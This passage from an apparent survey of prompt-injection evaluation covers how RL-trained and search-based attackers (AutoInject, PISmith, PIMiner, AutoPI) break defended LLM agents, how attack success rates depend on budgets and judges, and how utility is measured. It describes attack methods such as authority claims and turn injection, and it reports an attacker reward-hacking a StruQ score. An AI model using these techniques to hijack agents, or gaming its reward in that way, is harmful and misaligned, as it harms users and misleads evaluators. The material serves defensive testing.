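A check that reports only success or failure would score all three emails zero, so the attacker would have no reason to prefer the third, which nearly worked, to the first, which the filter blocked at once. Nasr and colleagues say that a yes-or-no score reduces the search to random guessing, so they added the critic and the written feedback.

Jailbreak attacks can often use a more gradual measure. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities can measure how likely it is to begin its answer by agreeing to help, and then look for changes that raise this probability. Chen and colleagues argue that this works poorly for prompt injection. The email assistant has to call a particular tool with a particular recipient and message, and making it more likely to agree doesn't make those details correct.

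The lack of a gradual signal is an even bigger problem for RL attacks, which change the attacking model's weights according to the rewards its texts earn. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the attacking model, considered as a rule that assigns a probability to every text it could write. GRPO has the model write a group of texts for the same case and compares their rewards. The advantage of a text, *A*, depends on its own reward, *r*, and on the rewards of the whole group:

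*A* = (*r* − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more probable and texts with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the changes small, a clipping rule limits how much the model can gain from changing a text's probability in one update, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its original behaviour. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected reward, whereas earlier methods needed an additional model to estimate it.

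Suppose the attacker writes eight emails and one succeeds, earning a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful email has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed email has an advantage of about −0.4, so the attacker learns to write more emails like the successful one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker has used eight queries and learns nothing from the rewards about how to change. If one email in a hundred would work, about 92 per cent of groups of eight would contain no success.

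Nasr and colleagues first gave their RL attacker the methodology section of the paper that described the defence. The attacker then worked in sessions of five rounds. In each round, it wrote a text, received the target's response and a score, analysed the result and tried again. The session's score was the best of the five. The attacker ran 32 independent sessions for each sample, or 160 attempts, and GRPO updated its weights by comparing the sessions. The attacker was a proprietary model with no safety training, so it had not learned to refuse the work.

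Nasr and colleagues based the scores on probabilities, so that attacks earned credit for partial progress. For StruQ, the score depended on the probability the target model assigned to the attacker's chosen phrase. For Data Sentinel, it combined the probability of the attacker's desired answer with the probability that the detector would return its secret key, and gave the second probability one and a half times the weight of the first. Calculating these scores requires more access than most outsiders would have.

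Even then, progress could be sudden. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early texts all failed and received similarly low scores. Midway through training, it found a few that partly evaded the check and quickly refined them into a precise attack. A developer who had stopped the test early would have seen no improvement in the scores and might have concluded that the defence was working. Against the other defences, the attacker's scores rose more smoothly.

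### Rewarding the better of two failures

AutoInject, built by Chen and colleagues, creates a gradual reward without access to the target's probabilities. It keeps the best text found so far for each test case. Whenever the attacking model writes a new one, a second model, usually GPT-4o-mini, receives both texts along with the user's task and the attacker's goal. This second model analyses which text is more likely to work, then picks one by outputting a single digit. AutoInject uses the probability that the second model assigns to the new text being better as a comparison score between 0 and 1.

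The full reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.7 × attack success + 0.3 × completion of the user's task + *w* × comparison score

The weight *w* on the comparison score starts at 0.8 and falls in steps, reaching 0.1 once the attacker has used half its query budget. Suppose two early emails fail, with comparison scores of 0.7 and 0.2. They contribute 0.56 and 0.16 to the reward, so GRPO can favour the first even though neither worked. Later in training, when successes are more common, outcomes count for much more than the comparison.

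The comparison score is only a guess, because the second model sees the two texts but not the target's responses to them. It may prefer an email that looks persuasive but would never fool the target. The score was still useful in an experiment on AgentDojo's 144 banking combinations. Against GPT-5 Nano, AutoInject had an ASR of 37 per cent. This fell to 25 per cent without the comparison score, to 19 per cent with the score but without updates to the attacking model's weights, and to 17 per cent with neither. Most of the score's benefit therefore came from using it in training. Against GPT-4.1 Nano, which is much easier to attack, removing the score lowered the ASR only from 98 to 95 per cent, because the attacker found enough real successes to learn from.

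AutoInject uses a small attacking model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the system adds to a standard AgentDojo injection. On the full benchmark, AutoInject's attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 58 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best fixed template. Against GPT-5 Nano, the rates were 11 per cent and less than 2 per cent respectively.

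Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with their own version of the evolutionary search, because Nasr and colleagues had not released their code. Both attacks used the same small model to write candidates, the same model to judge them and the same 260 queries, and neither had access to the target's replies. The two attacks performed similarly on two small open models. On the banking tasks with GPT-5 Nano, AutoInject succeeded in 37 per cent of cases and the evolutionary search in 14 per cent.

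This comparison favours training when the attacking model is weak and feedback is scarce, but it doesn't show that RL is better in general. The original search used a much more capable mutator, three times as many queries and the target's full output. Results for Meta-SecAlign-70B (MetaSecAlign in the previous section) show how much success rates can depend on the attacker. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 3 per cent of the cases that Chen and colleagues tried and AutoInject in 22 per cent, while the original search succeeded in 96 per cent of a different set of cases. Some of the gap arose because Chen and colleagues chose the 32 hardest combinations of tasks. Still, a developer who had run only AutoInject could have thought the model much safer than it was.

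Unlike the plausible office notices that the evolutionary search produced, one family of AutoInject's suffixes consisted of apparently meaningless strings built around a religious exclamation. The most successful of these strings worked on 70 of the 949 combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the strings came from examples in the attacking model's instructions, so the starting examples may influence which attacks a test finds.

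An outsider who can't observe the target could develop an attack on another model and use it unchanged on the target. Chen and colleagues tried this with suffixes developed against GPT-5 Nano. With the attacker's goal held constant across 16 banking tasks, the suffixes worked 45 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 2 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A low success rate in a transfer test may only mean that the attacker developed the attack on the wrong model. When AutoInject attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly on the full benchmark, it succeeded more than half the time.

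### Why gradients are less reliable on text

An attacker with the model's weights could try to use gradients, as attackers of image classifiers do. Gradients predict the effect of small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but a word can't change gradually into another word. The string-optimising algorithm GCG therefore calculates how a small change to a token's numerical representation would affect the attacker's score, then uses the result to choose replacement tokens to test. Because replacing a token is a much larger change than the calculation assumes, the predicted improvement may not appear.

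GCG is also slow. In its standard form, it tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 23 per cent for GCG on the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 42.5 per cent for AutoInject, even though GCG had access to the weights. GCG's usual objective, making agreement more probable, is also a poor match for a task that requires an exact tool call.

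Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. They used gradients successfully against RPO but did not try them on the other defences. Gradients are still useful when the tester has the weights and can include the defence in the calculation, as Derya and Sunar did when they targeted JBShield's detector.

### Training one attacker for many cases

AutoInject starts training again for every combination of a user task and an attacker goal. PISmith, Yin and colleagues' system, instead trains one attacking model on a collection of cases and then uses it on new ones. The attacker can query the defended model and observe its output, but has no access to its weights or probabilities. Yin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter attacking model on only 100 question-answering examples.

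PISmith also uses GRPO with a yes-or-no reward, and Yin and colleagues found two ways that rare successes impair training. The attacker learns to copy the particular features of the few texts that succeed, so its output becomes repetitive and it stops trying ideas that might work more widely. Even if its output stays varied, the many failures in each group can drown out the training signal from the few successes.

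To deal with repetition, PISmith monitors entropy, a measure of how varied the attacker's word choices are. If entropy falls below a set level, the training adds a reward for variety, which is larger when successes are rarer. The reward switches off above that level because otherwise the attacker could earn it by writing nonsense. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful texts by up to 5 when successes are rare. This multiplier falls steadily to 1 as the success rate approaches a chosen threshold.

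Yin and colleagues tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the defended model in the earlier experiments, and averaged the results over 13 sets of question-answering, document and coding tasks. Ordinary GRPO succeeded on 5 per cent of single attempts. Adding only the multiplier raised this to 9 per cent, and adding only the reward for variety raised it to 57 per cent. Adding both raised it to 87 per cent, and given ten attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in virtually every case. RL-Hammer, an earlier RL attack that trains on an undefended model alongside the defended one, succeeded on 48 per cent of single attempts.

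Most of these tasks required the attacker only to change a written answer. PISmith did less well on AgentDojo, where the agent has to carry out a complete action. Against GPT-5 Nano, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 38 per cent of cases. When Yin and colleagues added more varied agent tasks to the training, the figure rose to 75 per cent, so the lower figure was partly due to the attacker's narrow training. Some of the test cases were not new to the attacker, because it trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks and the test covered the whole benchmark.

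### Keeping a library of strategies

Search attacks such as PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which explores several lines of revision at once, don't change the attacking model's weights. Wang and colleagues put MUZZLE, which attacks web-browsing agents, in the same group. These attacks need no training before the test, but they start over with each case and don't reuse what they found in the previous one.

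*Agent Against Agent* presents PIMiner, a system that records this experience in words. After a series of attacks, a language model reads the transcripts and writes a file for each strategy that worked. The file describes the strategy, gives examples, and lists the models and tasks it suits and the conditions in which it fails. The system can narrow a strategy's recommended use after later failures. For a new case, another model selects up to three relevant files. The attacking model can then make up to ten attempts, using these files, notes on recent cases, and the results of its earlier attempts on the current case.

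Wang and colleagues built the library from 40 training cases on two benchmarks, with four target models. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker and tested PIMiner on new cases, including some with target models not used in training. On AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts in 87 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53 per cent against GPT-5.1 and 40 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in 3 per cent, which was one of only 30 test cases.

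The library also helped other attackers. When Wang and colleagues gave it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target, PAIR's ASR rose from 14 to 52 per cent on the other benchmark. PIMiner's results are therefore unlikely to be due only to a powerful attacking model. Developers can also read the strategies, which would be impossible if the attacker's experience existed only as changes to its weights.

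The table compares the systems on AgentDojo. The test cases differ, and the GPT-5 Mini result is for a different model, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

| System | What the attacker sees | Training before the test | Attempts per test case | ASR on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (Nasr and colleagues) | The target's output and any filter's score | None | Up to 800 | 75% on GPT-5 Mini |
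| AutoInject (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the attack succeeded and, optionally, whether the user's task did | None; trains on each test case | Up to 260 | 11% on GPT-5 Nano |
| PISmith (Yin and colleagues) | The target's output | One attacking model per target | 10 | 38% on GPT-5 Nano; 75% with broader training |
| PIMiner (Wang and colleagues) | Every step in training; final output and success in the test | A written library from 40 cases and four models | Up to 10 | 53% on GPT-5 Nano |

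Wang and colleagues conclude that PIMiner performs about as well as the best RL attacks, but their comparison with PISmith on AgentDojo only partly supports this. PIMiner did better on GPT-5 Nano, by 53 to 38 per cent, but it had practised on that model, and PISmith's result with broader training is higher still. On the two models PIMiner had not practised on, PISmith did better, by 78 to 73 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and by 81 to 63 per cent on GPT-4.1 Nano. PISmith's figures come from its own paper and cover the whole benchmark, while PIMiner's cover 30 cases. PISmith also writes ten texts for each case without using the results of the others, whereas PIMiner revises each text using the previous result.

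Costs are just as hard to compare. Wang and colleagues estimate that querying target models during PIMiner's training costs about $20, while an RL attacker might need 10,000 queries, which would cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. But the $20 excludes the models that write the attacks and maintain the library, which Wang and colleagues assume the user already pays for through a subscription. One of these is a frontier model, so they could cost more than the target queries.

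AutoInject needs little computing power of its own. Running the full 260 queries for one combination of tasks takes about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, and most of that time is spent waiting for the target to respond. Testing all 949 combinations could require nearly 247,000 queries, though the system stops early whenever an attack succeeds without disturbing the user's task. PISmith needs to be trained only once for use on many cases, and Yin and colleagues report that it needed fewer queries in total than the search attacks they compared it with. For a developer with only a few important scenarios, a search that needs no training may use fewer resources.

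Developers also have to budget for repeated tests. If they retrain the email assistant's filter, an attacker trained against the old version is no longer adaptive in the sense Athalye and colleagues require. PISmith would need retraining, and AutoInject and the evolutionary search would have to start again on every case. PIMiner could reuse its library and adapt to the new filter during its ten attempts, but Wang and colleagues tested how well the library transfers to new models, not to new versions of a defence.

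## What does a measured attack success rate show?

Two testers can correctly report different ASRs for the email assistant, depending on what they count. Suppose each malicious email has a 1 per cent chance of making the assistant leak a document. A tester who counts emails will report an ASR of 1 per cent. A tester who allows the attacker 100 emails per scenario and counts the scenarios in which at least one works could report an ASR of 63 per cent.

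### Success per attempt and success per scenario

If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is 1 per cent, this comes to about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 78 per cent after 150. Researchers often write the figure for a scenario as ASR@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts allowed.

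The two measures can differ greatly. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo scenarios for $20,000 in prizes. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Yet participants beat every challenge in the competition.

The rate per submission also depends on who is submitting and why. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9 per cent of submissions worked with no defence and 24 per cent worked with the PromptGuard filter. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The competition gave a prize for the shortest successful text on each challenge, so some people probably kept submitting variations of an attack that already worked.

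The formula predicts the results of real attacks poorly because attempts are rarely independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never succeed in the rest, the success rate per attempt is 1 per cent, and the share of scenarios breached is still 1 per cent after a thousand attempts on each.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. One of the attackers tested on AgentDojo was Climbing the Hill (CtH), a model trained with RL that writes all its attempts in advance and so can't learn from failures. Its first attempt succeeded in 42.6 per cent of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, ten attempts would have broken more than 99 per cent of them, but CtH had broken only 87.4 per cent after 100 attempts.

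An adaptive attacker can also do better than the formula suggests, because each failure helps it write the next attempt. In the earlier three-round example against the email assistant, the first email had almost no chance and the third nearly worked. An attacker can do worse than the formula suggests if it keeps revising one bad idea. A tester therefore has to make 150 attempts to find the ASR after 150 attempts.

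### Reporting the budget

A published attack success rate means little unless the developer states how many attempts the attacker had. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports Google's claim that its new model follows injected instructions in 0.7 per cent of cases, but doesn't give the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 0.7 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about half the time. The model is far more secure than in the first case if 0.7 per cent is the share of scenarios in which any of 100 attempts succeeds.

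Longer documents don't always settle such questions. Google's safety and security report on the model has 217 pages, but the blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant. He still calls the model's resistance to prompt injection world class. Damianakis and Psounis cite the same report and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to argue that every figure should be reported with the number of attempts the attacker was allowed.

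The developer should also say whether it measured the attack success rate on the model alone or on the whole product. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe training as one layer of protection, to which they add filters, policy checks and requests for confirmation. An attack that succeeds against the model may fail against the product, and a filter may hide a weakness that reappears when another company builds on the model without that filter.

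The form of the attempts can matter as much as their number. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models with single prompts and with attacks that continued over several turns. Ranking the models on both tests together gave a different order from ranking them on either test alone. A customer who chose a model by its single-prompt attack success rate might have chosen differently after seeing both results.

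### When every attempt fails

Suppose a tester draws 300 malicious emails at random from a large collection and all of them fail. If 1 per cent of the collection worked, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate across the collection is below about 1 per cent. After *n* random trials with no success, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

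The limit applies only to emails drawn in the same way from the same collection. If one in every 10,000 emails an attacker might write would fool the assistant, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 97 per cent of the time. An attacker who revises each email using feedback isn't sampling at random, and might find one within a few dozen attempts. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted AgentDojo's standard template every time but not the search attack.

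Testing 3,000 emails from the collection would lower the limit to about 0.1 per cent but would not address this problem. The tester also cannot apply the 3/*n* rule to 300 failures from a single adaptive search, since these may all be versions of two or three ideas. The failures show only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find a successful attack.

### When the judge is wrong

Every ASR also depends on the judge, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. For agents, the most reliable judge is usually a program that inspects the simulated accounts, because persuasive text can't change its result. But Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's checks sometimes failed during the competition, and they used human judges for the submissions that participants appealed.

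A program can also apply the wrong definition of success. In that competition, an attack earned points only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For the automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues required only the attacker's task, and they used this looser definition for the human results in their main findings too. The stricter definition is closer to what a thief wants, because a user who receives the expected summary is less likely to notice that the agent did something else.

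Another possible mistake is to credit the attacker with something the agent would have done anyway. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated tester designed to avoid this. It confirms a success only if fixed rules show that the harmful action took place and the transcript links the action to the injected text. A language model helps interpret unclear runs and diagnose failures, but cannot confirm a success by itself.

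Jailbreak tests usually need a model as the judge, because a program can't easily tell whether an answer contains useful advice on making a weapon. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be manipulated in the same ways as the models under test. The risk is greatest when the attacker trains on the judge's verdicts. In Nasr and colleagues' attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, part of the attacker's reward came from HarmBench's safety classifier, so the attacker could have learned to fool the classifier instead of obtaining harmful answers.

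In one test of StruQ, an attacker exploited the scoring, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Its score depended on how probable a certain phrase became, and it could choose the phrase as well as the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The high score did not measure whether StruQ could separate instructions from data. A tester can prevent this case by fixing the phrase in advance, but can find others only by reading the attacks.

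The StruQ attacker had a choice that the threat model should have ruled out. Extra knowledge can similarly inflate an ASR. Damianakis and Psounis tell their attacker what the user has just asked the agent to do, which the sender of a phishing email would rarely know. They call this threat model deliberately permissive and say their figures do not estimate the risk from real attackers.

A narrow threat model can make a defence look more effective than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted in. A test that placed attacks only in tool results would have recorded an improvement.

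The choice of test cases can distort the ASR too. Some attacks fail because the agent isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. To estimate how many, Damianakis and Psounis gave the agent each attacker's task 50 times as an ordinary user request. They treated the share of tasks that the agent completed at least once as a rough ceiling on the ASR.

When Nasr and colleagues tested the Protect AI filter, they removed some cases because the filter had deleted the secrets that the attacker was supposed to steal, mistaking them for attacks. The search attack succeeded more often against GPT-5 Mini with the filter than without it, perhaps partly because the two success rates cover different sets of cases.

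### How often, or in how many ways?

An attacker can reach a high ASR by using one trick in every scenario. The developer may then block that trick and believe that the application is much safer, although many others would have worked. ASPIRE, a system by He and colleagues, looks for distinct weaknesses. Like PI-Hunter, it maps the routes from outsiders' text to tools that can do damage. Its Explore component proposes tests of untried routes, and its Exploit component repeats and extends promising tests. He and colleagues count a vulnerability as a distinct combination of a harmful consequence, a method of injection and a place where the text was planted.

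With only the Exploit component, 45.5 per cent of ASPIRE's tests succeeded, and they revealed 24 distinct vulnerabilities. With only Explore, 40 per cent succeeded, but they revealed 81. With both, 52.4 per cent succeeded, and they revealed 96. A developer who compared the two components by attack success rate would have chosen Exploit, which found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as Explore.

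These percentages are shares of the tests that ASPIRE ran, so they can't be compared with an ASR per scenario. ASPIRE also chose the attacker's goals and wrote the user's requests. The earlier attack systems in the same study had to use fixed user tasks and succeeded in less than 1 per cent of tests. Some of ASPIRE's advantage may come from being able to choose combinations of goals and requests that were likely to work.

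Counting distinct vulnerabilities can also change which defence looks best. PIGuard reduced ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4 to 42 per cent, while MELON reduced it only to 51 per cent. But according to the figures that Damianakis and Psounis take from the study, MELON eliminated 18.8 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities and PIGuard 12.5 per cent. None of the defences compared, including Spotlighting, reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

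A result from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Damianakis and Psounis also cite, shows that a general search can underuse an effective technique. An adaptive attacker free to try any technique against the older model Gemini 3.8 Flash had an ASR of 40 per cent of scenarios at 150 attempts. The ASR rose to 64 per cent when the attacker could use only turn injection, which makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also have used turn injection, but its search did not exploit it fully.

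### Measuring technique coverage

Technique coverage is the share of known attack techniques that succeeded at least once in a test. Measuring it requires an agreed list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, a classification they had published earlier, which divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes concern the text's readability (an attacker may encode it or switch languages), its apparent author, how it is presented as an instruction, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the form of answer requested. By their count, the usual agent benchmarks include only two to four of the six classes.

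The attacking system, AutoPI, works through this list. It first tries a fixed template, which on AgentDojo is the benchmark's standard one. If the template fails, a language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. This model receives a definition of the sub-technique, the attacker's goal, the user's request and the document in which the text will appear. AutoPI then returns to the injections that failed. A judge model reads each transcript and gives a reason for the failure, such as the agent treating the text as data, and the writing model produces up to three new versions that keep the same sub-technique. AutoPI can make up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, but by default it stops at the first success.

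AutoPI needs no training and no access to the target's internal workings. It can also skip the list and revise the standard template up to 600 times. Damianakis and Psounis compared both strategies with three other adaptive attackers: CtH, PIMiner, and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to optimise injections for AgentDojo. The table gives the results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. In the ASR comparison, each attacker used roughly as much computing power, including any training, as AutoPI's full sweep, except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The coverage figures come from longer runs.

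| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | ASR | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 1 | 10% | 5 | – |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 43% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, revising the template | 601 | 68% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57% | 22 | 14.5 |
| CtH | 41 | 84% | 21 | At least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 99 per injection point, plus 5 repeats | 62%, without the hardest set of tasks | 21 | 2.9 |

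CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep, but more than 99 per cent of CtH's successes relied on a claim of authority. Six techniques, including encoding and fictional framing, worked only for AutoPI, but even this widest search missed three others that worked only for its rivals. Damianakis and Psounis claim that AutoPI solves more than 70 per cent of AgentDojo's scenarios, but that figure combines the successes of both strategies, which requires two complete runs.

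AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. They tried to correct for this by showing the labelling model only the text of each attack, without the name of the attacker or the intended technique. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's full sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5.

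Another check measured variety without the list, by converting the attacks to numerical representations and comparing how much these differed. With one text-encoding model, AutoPI's and PIMiner's attacks were about equally varied, and with another, PIMiner's were more varied. AutoPI's were more varied with both models when the comparison left out scenarios that the standard template had already broken. So AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied than PIMiner's on the harder scenarios, but by less than the totals of 31 and 22 suggest.

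The labels are also imperfect. Three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attack, and a label usually counted if two agreed. When checked against a reference set, a single call got about 11 per cent of its sub-technique labels wrong and missed about 13 per cent of those it should have given. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked some calls, which removed 10 per cent of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5 per cent of CtH's from the coverage figures.

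The results against Claude Haiku 5.5 are much less conclusive. Damianakis and Psounis say that AutoPI's ASR was 20 to 50 per cent higher than its rivals', but AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and CtH each broke five and the standard template alone broke four. AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could attempt. Even if the 97 scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, AutoPI's six successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent. The results show that Haiku 5.5 is hard to attack with these methods, but not which attacker is best.

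Which attack is more efficient depends on whether computing power or the number of attempts is limited. PIMiner's attacker writes thousands of words of reasoning and text for each attempt, so AutoPI can make many more attempts with the same computing power. Computing power is usually the limit for a developer testing a simulated assistant, and AutoPI's full sweep uses little of it to look for many kinds of weakness. The number of attempts matters more for a criminal, because every email may alert the victim. CtH broke 43 per cent of scenarios at the first attempt, the same share as AutoPI's full sweep broke with up to 529 attempts.

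For each scenario that AutoPI had broken, Damianakis and Psounis also replayed one successful attack against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that control what an agent is allowed to do. On the tasks that all three support, between 2.6 and 8.3 per cent of the attacks worked again. These percentages are lower bounds, because AutoPI did not adapt its attacks to these defences. Damianakis and Psounis did not test whether training a model on AutoPI's more varied attacks would make it more secure.

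### Do people find more than automated attackers?

In 2025, people still found attacks that automated methods missed. Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with the competition's participants on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of the combinations, with 800 queries for each, while at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29.

The comparison favours the human group, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the search had one run. If 200 people worked independently and each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98 per cent. Nasr and colleagues think the search would also have done much better with several independent runs, since its results varied so much.

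Individual people's results were closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so this comparison isn't exact either. The safest conclusion is that a large group of motivated people found weaknesses that one run of an automated attack missed. Automated attackers have since improved, and Wallace and colleagues later compared GPT-Red's attacks with human ones.

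Test attacks can also come from people. Dziemian and colleagues ran a large public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), and released a benchmark from it called IPI Arena. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the benchmark, and that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of the competition's attacks. Participants may have adapted those attacks to the models they faced, but the attacks are static when a developer replays them against a new model. Damianakis and Psounis also cite the competition's finding that a model's robustness depends more on its family than on its general capability.

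The public version of IPI Arena has 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and computer control. Each has up to four conditions for success, often including that the agent hides the harmful action from the user. Damianakis and Psounis attacked these scenarios adaptively, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner broke 16 scenarios, CtH broke 15 and AutoPI's full sweep broke 14. Of the 21 scenarios that PIMiner had not trained on, AutoPI broke 10, PIMiner 9 and CtH 8.

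The same Qwen model also acted as the judge, simulated the tools and wrote AutoPI's attacks. It produced no usable text for 24 per cent of the sweep's attempts, because it refused to help with some of the attacker's goals. AutoPI's ASR might therefore have been higher if a model that refused less often had written the attacks.

People influence automated tests too, through the instructions they give the attacking model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured this influence in tests of whether models would produce harmful content. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five open models, 22,500 in total.

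The ASR was higher when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. It was also higher when the instructions included examples, and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The evidence on specificity is stronger because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately and left most of the other wording alone, whereas the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers publish their instructions along with their results, because readers might otherwise be unable to tell why two teams with the same attacking model, target and budget reported different ASRs.

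## How is usefulness to ordinary users measured apart from security?

To measure how a defence affects legitimate users, a tester has to give the defended application ordinary tasks and check how well it performs them. This requires a separate test with its own data, because users and attackers send different inputs and respond differently when the application refuses.

### Why attackers and users need separate tests

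Suppose a developer tests the email assistant's filter on 1,000 emails, half of them attacks, and it classifies 95 per cent of each half correctly, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. If only one in 1,000 emails in the user's real inbox is an attack, the filter will flag about 51 of every 1,000, and 50 of those will be legitimate. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate on the same inbox. Accuracy depends on how many attacks the tester includes, so separate error rates for attacks and legitimate emails are more informative.

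Usefulness is easier to measure than security because most users, unlike attackers, don't change their behaviour when the defence changes. If a random sample of *n* legitimate emails causes no false alarms, the 3/*n* rule gives a reliable upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because ordinary correspondents aren't searching for an email that the filter gets wrong.

Some tests do not measure usefulness to ordinary users. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises InjecAgent, an older benchmark for agents, because it reports an attack success rate but no measure of utility, so an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect result.

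### AgentDojo's three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced three measures that researchers still use. A "security case" here is one user task paired with one attacker goal.

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
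- Targeted ASR is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task in the same way as it checks the attacker's, by inspecting the agent's answer and the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4o on the 97 user tasks without attacks cost $4 in 2024, compared with $35 for the 629 security cases.

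Each measure can change while the other two stay the same. The figures in this table are invented.

| Version of the email assistant | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Can also arrange meetings across time zones | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| Stops work when it finds an attack, instead of deleting the email | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| Can send email only to the user's contacts | 80% | 60% | 5% |

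In the second row, the assistant can do a new task, but fails at it whenever a malicious email is present. In the third, the filter catches the same attacks as before, but the user no longer gets a summary when it catches one. In the last, the assistant still abandons the user's task to follow the attacker's instructions, but most of its messages to outsiders now fail. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would notice just the last change.

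The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 also differed on these measures. The attack was a fixed text instruction to the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |

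Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it failed three-quarters of the user tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often can't carry out the attacker's task even when the injection fools them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the designers of another benchmark, who call this "security by incompetence". The protection would disappear if the developer switched to a more capable model. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about the same share of user tasks under attack, but the attacker succeeded three times as often against Sonnet.

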